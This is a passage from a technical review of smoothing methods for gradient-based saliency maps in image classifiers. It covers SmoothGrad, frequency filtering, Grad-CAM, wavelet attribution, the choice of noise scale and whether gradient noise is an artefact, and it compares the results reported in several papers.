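| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
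| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.003 → 0.005 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

A filtered raw gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad and took about a fiftieth of the time. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and needs no gradient, still scored highest, at 0.41, but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered gradient. SmoothGrad improved the most with filtering, so averaging over noisy inputs evidently leaves much fine spatial detail in the map.

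Gains were mostly smaller on other networks. Filtering raised the raw gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and from 0.09 to 0.10 on a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's score rose by 0.03 and 0.06, respectively.

Filtering the finished map helped less than filtering the gradient. SmoothGrad reached 0.32 with the map filtered and 0.37 with the gradient filtered. Averaging and filtering are both linear, so their order alone makes no difference. Some other step must explain the gap, perhaps taking absolute values between the two.

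### Tuning on the measure that improves

One objection to these results is that Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the same measure that then improved. Testing on new images partly answers this, because the cut-off could not have been fitted to peculiarities of those images. However, a cut-off chosen on one set of images doesn't always help on another. Since "no filtering" was among the options, the score could not fall on the images used for tuning, but on the test images it fell slightly for VarGrad, and from 0.11 to 0.07 for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt.

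Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the measure favours smooth maps, which new images can't reveal. They scored maps that contained one soft spot at a random position, and maps with the same pixel values scattered at random. The soft-spot maps scored −0.018 and the scattered maps 0.041, compared with 0.189 for the raw gradient. Smoothness alone therefore did not raise the score, but it might still do so for a map that is already informative.

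The separate insertion and deletion scores suggest that it does. In a further test, Muzellec and colleagues replaced missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros. Filtering the raw gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but it also raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. All the improvement therefore came from insertion, the test that *Making Sense of Dependence* found to favour spread-out maps. SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 when noise replaced zeros, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the test fills in missing pixels.

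Muzellec and colleagues also point out that stability, which they did not use for tuning, improved for most methods. This is weaker support than it seems, because removing some frequencies from two gradients can't increase the distance between them. Stability would therefore tend to improve even if the filter removed real information.

A third measure, μFidelity, hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the model's score with the sum of the hidden pixels' attributions. Filtering hardly changed it, with the raw gradient going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues think this measure favours fine-grained maps, because their maps of scattered random pixels scored 0.31 and their maps of soft spots only 0.14.

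Together, the results support using filtered maps to choose which regions to restore first, but they give much less support to the idea that the detail removed by filtering was noise.

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, criticise FORGrad for using the same cut-off for every image and for suppressing only high frequencies. Their method perturbs the coarse and fine parts of the input image by separate amounts and builds a map from the resulting gradients. On two of five networks, it achieved the best insertion scores when it favoured fine detail. This result concerns frequencies in the image rather than in the map, so it doesn't directly contradict FORGrad, but it suggests that fine detail is more useful for explaining some networks than others. Better insertion scores did not reliably come with better localisation, and Yavari and colleagues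 advise checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure.

*Bifocal* (2026) states a condition that would justify filtering, although the map it smooths is not an explanation but a guide to which parts of an image a language model should discard. The paper's premise is that if a map has equal energy at all high frequencies, it contains noise that is independent from cell to cell. Researchers can check a map's spectrum for this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that the detail is noise. A map with a single bright pixel also has equal energy at every frequency, even if the model uses only that pixel.

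### Grad-CAM's built-in filter

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces smooth maps without a separate filtering step. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one, Aᵏ, records how strongly some pattern is present at each position. For a class score S, Grad-CAM computes

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over all positions (i, j)

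map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between grid points.

Grad-CAM smooths in two ways. First, it averages the derivatives over all positions in each feature map, which is the heaviest possible blur because it leaves one number per feature map. Second, it computes the saliency map on a coarse grid. In VGG16, this grid has 14 × 14 positions for a 224 × 224 image, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart and the saliency map can't show finer detail, even if the network uses it.

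Grad-CAM does not trace the score back to the pixels, so its enlarged map is not a blurred pixel gradient, and the exact meaning of K∇f(x) does not apply to it. The method treats each grid position as representing the part of the image beneath it, although the activation there may depend on a much larger area.

A variant called Grad-CAM++ discards negative derivatives and gives each position its own weight, calculated from second and third derivatives. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) averages the first, second and third derivatives over noisy copies of the image and puts the averages into the formula for the weights. The formula contains a ratio, and a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios, so the result is not an average of Grad-CAM++ maps. The paper's printed formula also has a first derivative where the Grad-CAM++ formula has a second,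 and the paper does not explain the difference.

The evidence for Smooth Grad-CAM++ is a few pictures made with five noisy copies of the input. Omeiza and colleagues report that the map covers more of a dog's body and a water bird's legs than the maps from earlier methods. They give no scores, so there is no evidence that the extra coverage reflects what the network uses.

### Blurring until the signs separate

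Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested whether heavy blurring could make pixel-level maps localise as well as Grad-CAM's. They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and explained the score for one class at a time. They measured localisation as the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's photograph, so a uniform map scores 25%.

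Unblurred gradient maps were only slightly better than uniform maps. A Gaussian blur greatly improved Integrated Gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18. With the widest blur (a standard deviation of 64 pixels), Integrated Gradients on VGG11 located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM. Each photograph was 224 pixels wide, so a map this blurred can show which photograph matters but gives little information about where the evidence lies within it.

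The improvement depends on blurring the signed scores. Suppose half the pixels in the target photograph score +3 and half −2, while in each of the other three photographs half score +2 and half −3. Only a third of the positive attribution falls on the target. A wide enough blur averages the scores to +0.5 in the target photograph and −0.5 in the others, except near the borders, and localisation rises to almost 100%. Rao and colleagues saw a similar separation in their maps, with positive scores concentrated on the target and negative scores elsewhere.

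As the blur widened, Integrated Gradients also succeeded and failed more often on the same images as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, the rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80, then fell to 0.71 with the widest blur. This fits the view that Grad-CAM has a built-in filter.

The same blur did not help gradient-times-input maps on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step that centres the values inside a network around zero. In a ReLU network, gradient-times-input scores add up to the class score minus the combined effect of the network's constants. If centring makes the signs of the contributions nearly random and leaves the evidence in the constants, local averaging cannot recover it. Blurring did help on VGG11, which has no batch normalisation, but the benefit disappeared when they used a version that has it.

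Rao and colleagues also compared their blur with SmoothGrad, which used 15 noisy copies and the best noise level between 1% and 30%. The blur gave clearly better localisation, except for gradient-times-input maps on ResNet18. But localisation is a valid test only if the network's evidence comes from the right photograph. If two of the photographs show dogs, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's class.

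A stricter test processes the photographs separately, so that three of them cannot affect the score. Unblurred gradient maps passed almost perfectly, while blurred maps leaked some attribution across the borders. The leaked values are correct for spots of light that overlap the photograph connected to the score, but wrong for the individual pixels where they appear. Grad-CAM failed more seriously. When the same class appeared in two corners, it highlighted both, because averaging the derivatives over positions had removed the difference between them.

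A follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), notes that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't check the scores within the connected photograph.

### Smoothing without gradients

Smoothing also affects methods that hide patches of an image and measure how the output changes. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the components of such methods in over 300 ways and used the combinations to explain the predictions of three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

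They divided each image into either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 super-pixels, and faded patches to a constant colour with soft-edged masks. Several rules can turn the resulting outputs into a score wₛ for each patch s. One option is to give every pixel in the patch that score. The smoothed alternative gives pixel p a weighted average,

wₚ = Σₛ wₛ Mₛ(p) / Σₛ Mₛ(p)

where Mₛ(p) is how strongly the mask for patch s affects p. This is in effect a blur of the patch scores. Both options use the same network outputs, so any difference between them comes from the smoothing alone.

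The measure was the average class probability when low-scoring pixels were removed first, minus the average when high-scoring pixels were removed first. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over networks and sampling schemes. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) measures the average drop when a patch is hidden, and SHAP fits a weighted linear model to estimate Shapley values.

| Patches and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
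|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per patch | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Super-pixels, one score per patch | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Super-pixels, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the scoring rule, which usually gets more attention. The table supports this for grids, where smoothing adds 1.6 to 2.1 points and the best and worst rules differ by at most 1.3. With super-pixels, smoothing adds only 0.5 to 0.8 points, less than the difference between rules. The number of altered images matters far more than smoothing or the scoring rule. With random sampling, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 altered images and 24.1 with 400.

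Part of the gain from smoothing may come from breaking ties. The test removes a tenth of the pixels at a time, and when all the pixels in a patch have the same score, it removes them in an arbitrary order. Smoothing gives these pixels different scores, which determine the order instead. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that nobody knows whether a better score on this measure makes a map more useful to people.

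### Separating scales with wavelets

A low-pass filter discards fine detail, whether or not the network uses it. Wavelet attribution keeps the detail but separates it from the coarse structure. A wavelet transform W describes an image by coefficients z, each of which gives the strength of a small pattern at one position and scale. The image is x = W⁻¹z, so by the chain rule

∂f/∂z = (W⁻¹)ᵀ∇f(x)

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of these derivatives as the explanation. The formula resembles the one for a blurred gradient, with wavelet patterns in place of soft-edged spots. But W is invertible, so the signed derivatives contain all the information in the raw gradient.

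The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, combines two neighbouring derivatives g₁ and g₂ into a coarse score (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and a fine score (g₁ − g₂)/√2. For the subtracting model, with derivatives 1 and −1, the coarse score is 0 and the fine score is 1.41. A blurred map of this model is blank, whereas the wavelet map correctly shows that the model responds only to fine differences.

In aerial photographs, the scales correspond to physical sizes. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) studies a network that detects rooftop solar panels in images where details of one to two pixels correspond to objects 10 to 20 cm across. It uses a method from *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), which masks wavelet coefficients and observes how the output changes instead of computing a gradient. In one image, a solar panel mattered at three scales,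 while a swimming pool mattered only at the scale of four to eight pixels. An ordinary saliency map would have highlighted both places without showing this difference in scale.

Kasmi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of coefficients that a classifier needs. They could set up to 90% of the coefficients to zero without lowering the class score, and the rest mainly represented texture and edges. If a network responds to small changes in fine texture, its gradient must contain high spatial frequencies, so a low-pass filter removes real information along with any noise.

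In Kasmi and colleagues' main comparison, on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, wavelet maps with input averaging scored 0.386 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.107 for Grad-CAM and 0.009 for ordinary SmoothGrad. These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers redefined the test for their method to insert and delete wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few coarse coefficients can restore a blurry but recognisable picture, while the same number of pixels gives only scattered dots. On μFidelity, the wavelet maps had no advantage over SmoothGrad (0.213 versus 0.222).

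## How much to smooth

The noise scale σ can change which pixel an explanation ranks first. In the worked example from the SmoothGrad section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 3x₂, SmoothGrad gives pixel 1 a score of 1 + 5e^(−1250σ²) at the origin and always gives pixel 2 a score of 3. Pixel 1 ranks first until σ reaches 0.027, where the scores are equal, and pixel 2 ranks first beyond that. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to input changes of different sizes.

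Researchers mostly set σ by convention and by looking at maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* sets σ to 5–20% of the input range and uses about 50 copies, based on Smilkov and colleagues' advice and on pictures made with different settings. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses σ = 0.1 and 20 copies. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people who tune σ by eye are tempted to stop when the explanation matches what they expected. They analyse σ's effect in terms of frequency and propose two ways to avoid leaving the choice to the user.

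### The band that gets through

Frequency here is along pixel values, not across the image. Suppose the score contains a wave of height 1 that repeats ω times per unit of brightness. Differentiating it multiplies its height by 2πω, and averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by e^(−2π²σ²ω²). SmoothGrad does both, and the combined factor is

2πω · e^(−2π²σ²ω²)

This is zero at ω = 0, rises to a peak at ω = 1/(2πσ) and falls back towards zero, so the operation is a band-pass filter, meaning that it keeps a middle range of frequencies. With σ = 0.1, the peak is at 1.6 repeats per unit of brightness, and a wave there contributes up to 6.07 to the averaged derivative. A wave that repeats 0.5 times per unit contributes up to 2.99, and one that repeats five times contributes at most 0.23.

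SmoothGrad responds most to variations in the score that complete one cycle over 2πσ units of brightness. At the usual noise scales of 10–20%, one cycle spans 63–126% of the range from black to white. With ordinary settings, SmoothGrad therefore responds most to very broad trends in the score and hardly at all to the small fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues wanted to remove.

The peak comes from comparing waves of equal height at a fixed σ. Raising σ weakens every wave because the exponential factor shrinks, but it weakens fast waves sooner than slow ones, which changes their ranking.

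Changing the noise level can also change the sign of a pixel's score. If the trend for pixel 1 were −x₁ instead of x₁, its score would be −1 + 5e^(−1250σ²), which is 4 without noise, zero at σ = 0.036 and −1 at σ = 0.1. Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad maps of ImageNet photographs in which some pixels change sign between noise levels. A negative score therefore means that the pixel lowers the class score at that scale, but it may raise the class score at another.

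Averaging signed gradients can also hide a pixel's influence. The derivative of x² is 2x, so at x = 0 the noisy derivatives cancel and SmoothGrad gives zero at every σ, even though moving the pixel in either direction raises the score. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this a serious fault because they think an attribution should reflect a pixel's total contribution. The average squared derivative is 4σ² rather than zero, which is one of their reasons for preferring SmoothGrad-Squared.

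### The formula for squared gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues also derive a frequency formula for SmoothGrad-Squared, in which a wave of frequency ω contributes in proportion to ω²e^(−8π²σ²ω²). Squared gradients therefore pass a band of frequencies too, and heavy noise removes high-frequency waves from the map.

A single sine wave is enough to test this. Let f(x) = sin(ax), where a = 2πω. The derivative is a·cos(ax), and its average square at x = 0 is

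E[a² cos²(aε)] = (a²/2)(1 + e^(−2a²σ²))

As σ grows, this approaches a²/2, but the published formula, rewritten in terms of a, is proportional to a²e^(−2a²σ²), which approaches zero. The published formula can't be right, because an average of squares is zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the ripple 0.1 sin(50x₁) alone. The published formula is scaled to be correct when there is no noise.

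| σ | Average derivative | Average squared derivative | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.41 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| 0.02 | 3.03 | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 12.5 | 0.0001 |

The error is in the appendix that derives the formula. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivative near one input x, which gives the integral of f′(t)² p(t − x), where p is the noise distribution. This equals the energy (the integral of the square) of the product f′(t)·√p(t − x). The appendix instead defines g as the convolution of f′ with √p and derives the spectrum of g correctly, but its last lines treat the energy of g as if g were the product. The energy of g is actually the integral, over all inputs, of the square of a local average of the derivative.

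The difference matters because multiplying two functions convolves their spectra instead of multiplying them, which spreads each frequency over its neighbours without damping the high ones. Squaring a derivative such as a·cos(ax) gives a constant, a²/2, plus a wave of twice the frequency. Averaging over noise removes the wave and leaves the constant. The published formula has the correct exponential factor for the wave but omits the constant.

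A second check of the published formula doesn't rely on sine waves. The formula uses only the power spectrum of f, which records how strong each frequency is but not where its peaks fall. Shifting a function leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so for a model with one pixel the formula gives the same value at every brightness. If the model's output has one steep step, the value is the same far from the step as on it. Mehrpanah and colleagues note a version of this problem, which is that without noise the formula has the same form wherever the input lies. They call this counterintuitive and attribute it to having placed the origin at the input.

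The band-pass result for signed averages remains valid because it doesn't use this step. Their claim that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory rankings when σ changes is also true, but their proof fails. The proof takes two pixels, each with a single wave of equal strength, and uses the formula to conclude that the faster wave ranks first at low noise and the slower one at high noise. With the exact expression, if both waves are steepest at the input, the faster wave ranks first at every σ.

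Reversals can also happen because more noise makes the ripple more important, the opposite of what the published formula predicts. Replacing the sine in the worked example with a cosine puts the ripple's crest at the origin, where its slope is zero. The average squared derivative for pixel 1 is then 1 + 12.5(1 − e^(−5000σ²)), which rises from 1 toward 13.5 as σ increases, while pixel 2 stays at 9. Pixel 1 overtakes pixel 2 at σ = 0.014.

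Mehrpanah and colleagues observe that SmoothGrad-Squared maps of real networks get smoother as σ increases. One possible explanation is a ripple that exists only close to the input, which wider noise would sample less often. Another is that the network's gradients weaken when its input is mostly noise.

### Choosing one scale, or averaging over many

Their first remedy picks the σ whose frequency band best matches the network's own spectrum. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves regardless of their size. Nobody can compute the full spectrum of an image classifier, but under their formula the similarity is proportional to

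σ^(5/2) × (sum of the SmoothGrad-Squared scores over all pixels)

so one computes maps at several noise scales and keeps the scale with the largest result. Unlike the procedure for choosing FORGrad's cut-off, this doesn't tune on insertion and deletion scores.

Because the formula is wrong, the rule raises σ as long as doubling it divides the total squared gradient by less than about 5.7, instead of maximising a similarity between spectra. For a linear model the total never changes, so the rule always chooses the largest available σ, even though every σ gives the same map. It also chooses the largest σ in the worked example. On real networks it finds a maximum because squared gradients eventually shrink fast enough as σ grows. The rule still makes the choice reproducible, but there is no longer a reason to think that the chosen scale reveals the most about the network.

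The second remedy, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over all noise scales from zero to a maximum, weighting each equally. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise scale σ at which each pixel's squared gradient is largest. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret a low σ as a sign that the network's use of the pixel is fragile. In one of their examples, the network relies on an animal's nose, and the nose is a more stable feature for it than the rest of the head.

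Averaging over scales means choosing a maximum σ instead of a single σ. If signed SmoothGrad maps were averaged this way, pixel 1 in the worked example would rank first for any maximum below about 0.063, and pixel 2 for any larger one. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the maximum by tracking the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. Entropy should keep rising as noise obscures the image, but for ResNet50 on ImageNet it rose and then fell, and on Food101, a set of food photographs, it levelled off. They set the maximum just before entropy stopped rising, partly because the maps looked worse beyond that point.

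They tested both remedies on 10,000 ImageNet images. The table gives deletion scores, for which lower is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10% noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, scale chosen by similarity | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| RISE | 0.174 | 0.298 |

On the transformer, both remedies clearly beat the fixed 10% rule, and choosing the scale by similarity also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. On ResNet50, both did worse than the fixed rule on deletion, so a principled scale is not reliably better than a conventional one by this measure.

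The methods in this comparison differ in more than scale. For ordinary SmoothGrad, Mehrpanah and colleagues added noise to the image at full strength. For their own methods, they faded the image as they added more noise, which kept the overall magnitude of the input steady. The noisy copies therefore centre on a dimmer version of the image, much like points on the path used by Integrated Gradients, and this dimming may account for some of the difference in scores.

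The results are also weak evidence for squaring. To rank pixels by signed methods, Mehrpanah and colleagues used the negative of the gradient because their formula for the signed average contains a minus sign. That sign is a matter of notation and cancels with another in the spectrum, so a score that rises with brightness has a positive average gradient. Published SmoothGrad maps usually show absolute values, which rank pixels differently from either signed version.

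The σ that scores best may depend on whether the test removes single pixels or small blobs. Mehrpanah and colleagues removed one pixel at a time. They point out that removing blobs acts as another low-pass filter, which can compensate for too little smoothing in the explanation.

Blur Integrated Gradients, an earlier method from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), follows a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image instead of a path from a black baseline. It can identify how blurred the image is when the network recognises the object. Its scale is spatial and corresponds to visible detail, whereas the scale in an ArgLens map is an amount of noise in pixel values.

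### Measured sensitivity to the settings

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much explanations depend on settings that users choose casually. They used 1,735 ImageNet images and two classifier architectures, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input.

Bansal and colleagues held SmoothGrad's σ at 0.15 and compared the map from 50 noisy copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps barely changed for the robust networks. For the ordinary networks, they agreed less well on all three similarity measures, and in one example the pixel-by-pixel difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was over five times as large for the ordinary ResNet as for the robust one. All the maps looked stable to the eye. Because σ was fixed, the differences are sampling error. Bansal and colleagues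 also report that SmoothGrad is highly sensitive to σ, and using more copies can't remove that sensitivity.

Other methods were no more stable. LIME gave a different map when only its random seed changed, and Fong and Vedaldi's masks changed with the blur radius and the number of optimisation steps. Accuracy scores averaged over the dataset hardly changed. A setting can therefore do well on a benchmark and still leave the explanation of a particular image undetermined.

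Bansal and colleagues also found that more averaging made an ordinary network's SmoothGrad map look more like the raw gradient of its robust counterpart, which has different weights. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, rose by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. In one example it rose from 0.52 for the raw gradient to 0.74 with 800 noisy copies. They warn that users could mistake one network's behaviour for another's. The higher similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the networks work alike, since removing random specks from one map makes it resemble any clean map of the same object.

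Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how much the explanation of a single image depends on σ. Their measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between the squared map without noise and the maps at many noise scales. Across 1,000 images, it had no clear relationship with the entropy of the prediction, so a confident prediction does not guarantee that its explanation is insensitive to σ.

### A separate scale for each pixel

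AdaptGrad, which Zhou and colleagues propose in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, is designed to reduce the share of noisy pixel values that fall out of range, which is 12.62% for SmoothGrad with 20% noise. Zhou and colleagues regard the model's response to such values as meaningless. AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise scale, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

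σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2))

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the bell curve, and c is the desired probability of staying in range. Zhou and colleagues recommend c = 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. On a range from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel then gets σ = 0.22 and a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045. The formula is stricter than c implies, because a denominator of 2.24 keeps the noise within the shorter distance 97.5% of the time, and 1.96 would be enough for 95%. For pixel values spread evenly over the range, Zhou and colleagues calculate that 1.4% of noisy values fall outside it, compared with 16% for SmoothGrad.

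AdaptGrad sets σ = 0 for a pixel that is fully black or fully white. Noise in other pixels still affects that pixel's derivative, but the method doesn't average over the pixel's own brightness. In the worked example, where brightness runs from −0.5 to 0.5, pixel 1 gets an AdaptGrad score of 1 at mid-grey but keeps its raw derivative of 5.96 at the white end. The trend and the ripple are the same at both points, so the difference comes almost entirely from how much noise AdaptGrad adds. Most of the background in images of handwritten digits is exactly black, and the same problem affects deep shadows and overexposed skies in photographs.

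Because a Gaussian is symmetric, the shorter distance to an end of the range limits the added noise on both sides. Zhou and colleagues accept that AdaptGrad may therefore retain more of the raw gradient's noise, and they concede that c is still an empirical choice. A lopsided distribution could use the room on the longer side, but for an input value at the end of the range, it would average only over changes in one direction.

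In Zhou and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, AdaptGrad's maps were sparser than SmoothGrad's on all three networks. On VGG16, for example, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, SmoothGrad 0.533 and the raw gradient 0.542. Sparser maps are not necessarily more accurate. The tests also don't isolate the benefit of staying in range, because for evenly spread pixel values AdaptGrad's average σ is about 0.11, little more than half of SmoothGrad's 0.2, and they did not compare the two methods at a similar average noise level. On invariance to a constant shift in the data, AdaptGrad scored 0.3480, close to the raw gradient's 0.3483, while SmoothGrad scored 0.3625, as would be expected if AdaptGrad simply smooths less.

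### Noisy inputs unlike the data

An image can have every pixel within the valid range and still look unlike anything in the training set, as a photograph covered in static does. AdaptGrad produces such images as readily as SmoothGrad does. Sarpong and Commey list these off-manifold perturbations, which move inputs away from the region where real data lie, among the common causes of failure in attribution methods.

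The number of pixels makes this worse. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With noise of σ = 0.1 on each, a noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8 from the original, and almost every copy lies between 38.6 and 39.0. The copies form a thin shell around the image, with practically none close to it, even though each pixel changes only modestly. The network's behaviour for small changes to the whole image therefore contributes almost nothing to the average.

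The fall in entropy on ImageNet suggests that classifiers do behave strangely on such inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer two explanations: the noise takes images outside the range of the training data, and inputs with larger values produce larger scores, which the classifier's final step turns into unjustified confidence. Gradients at those points accurately describe how the network responds to noise, not to ordinary images.

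This assumption is more explicit in optimisation theory, which uses the same kind of smoothing. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) smooths a function by averaging it over a small ball around each point. Near the edge of the permitted region, this requires values from outside the region, so the paper assumes that those values are available and that the same limits on the function's size and slope hold there. One could test the corresponding assumption for a trained network by checking how its accuracy and confidence change at the chosen σ.

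For data other than images, the units of σ also have to be chosen. In a table, one column may record age in years and another income, so a single σ cannot suit both. Independent noise also breaks the relationships between columns. For example, if we add noise with a standard deviation of 5 years to both the age and the work experience of a 30-year-old who has worked for 10 years, then in about 39% of the copies the person has been working since before they turned 18. Categories such as blood group have no values in between. In text, the noise has to be added to the vectors that represent words, and a shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

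Sarpong and Commey describe the same dilemma for methods that replace missing features. One can draw the replacement without regard to the remaining features, which is easy but creates impossible combinations, or draw it from cases that match them, which stays close to real data but requires estimating how all the features vary together. The two approaches are equivalent only if the features are independent. SmoothGrad also ignores how features vary together, because it adds independent Gaussian noise to each one. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own framework, since such noise can't account for the structure of the data, and they see it as a particular obstacle for graphs and time series.

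## Is the noise in the model or in the explanation method?

Choosing a noise scale or a cut-off frequency assumes that part of the raw gradient should be removed, which is reasonable only if that part doesn't matter. Muzellec and colleagues argue that the gradient's fine detail is an artefact of the way networks shrink images. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that it reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes. Neither group attributes the detail to errors in calculating the gradient, since backpropagation gives the exact derivative apart from rounding.

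### The case for an artefact

Muzellec and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. Fine detail enters the gradient at max-pooling and strided layers.
2. It also appears in untrained networks, so training did not put it there.
3. Without it, the gradient predicts small changes in the output about as well.

They conclude that the detail is "non-informative" and that one can treat it as noise.

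For the first premise, they followed the gradient backwards through a trained ResNet50 and measured its spatial spectrum at each layer. The gradient became abruptly grainier at each max-pooling step between blocks and changed little within a block. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each patch, greatly reduced the grain. VGG16 behaved similarly. Moving its pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also reduced the grain, but moving it four pixels at a time did not increase it.

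Strided convolutions leave a pattern in the gradient because their window skips positions, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 2 × 2 window that moves two pixels at a time and has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth, which looks like a checkerboard. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) also attributes checkerboard gradients in image classifiers to strided convolutions.

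For the second premise, an untrained ResNet50 showed a similar layer-to-layer pattern to the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly grainier gradients than its trained version. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the gradient of a random linear model is white noise, even without pooling. So grain in a map is not evidence that a network has learned to use fine detail. The trained network may still use fine detail, though, because the same pooling and strides operate whenever it makes a prediction.

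### How well a filtered gradient predicts

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Muzellec and colleagues tested it with the first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x), where ε is a small change to the image. They put gradients filtered by different amounts into the formula and compared each prediction's error with that of the full gradient. As controls, they also used a gradient of zeros, a gradient with its values shuffled among the pixels, and random noise.

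On ResNet50, even heavily filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the full gradient. The three substitutes (a zero gradient, a shuffled gradient and randomly placed soft spots) all did worse. On ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient, and the soft spots had at least twice its error. The soft spots are also smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the filtered gradient's success.

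However, the result depends on the kind of change in ε, because a filtered gradient does not account for any change made up only of frequencies above the cut-off. This can matter a lot, as it does for the model that adds up every other pixel in a strip, here ten pixels long. The model's blurred gradient is ½ everywhere.

| Change to the strip | Actual change in score | Prediction from the blurred gradient |
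|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Brighten the pixels the model uses by 0.1 and darken the others by 0.1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Change each pixel at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | Typically 0.22 up or down | Typically wrong by 0.16 |

For random changes, a gradient of zeros would typically be wrong by 0.22, so the blurred gradient does better than that but still leaves half the variance unexplained. The Taylor test supports removing fine detail for changes like those tested, but it can't rule out that the detail matters for others. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite one-pixel attacks, in which altering a single pixel changes the classification, as evidence that networks sometimes rely on individual pixels.

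### Irrelevant features

Kim and colleagues instead attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. To show that a map can highlight such features, they replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. It reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the network trained on normal images. The patch contained no information about the class, yet the raw gradient was clearly nonzero in that corner. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful.

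The experiment shows that a map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but the map may still describe the network accurately. The patch never varied during training, so the network had no examples that could teach it to ignore changes there. If changing the patch would change the score, a nonzero gradient is correct. Using a new random patch in each image would have been a stronger test, because training would then have discouraged sensitivity to the patch.

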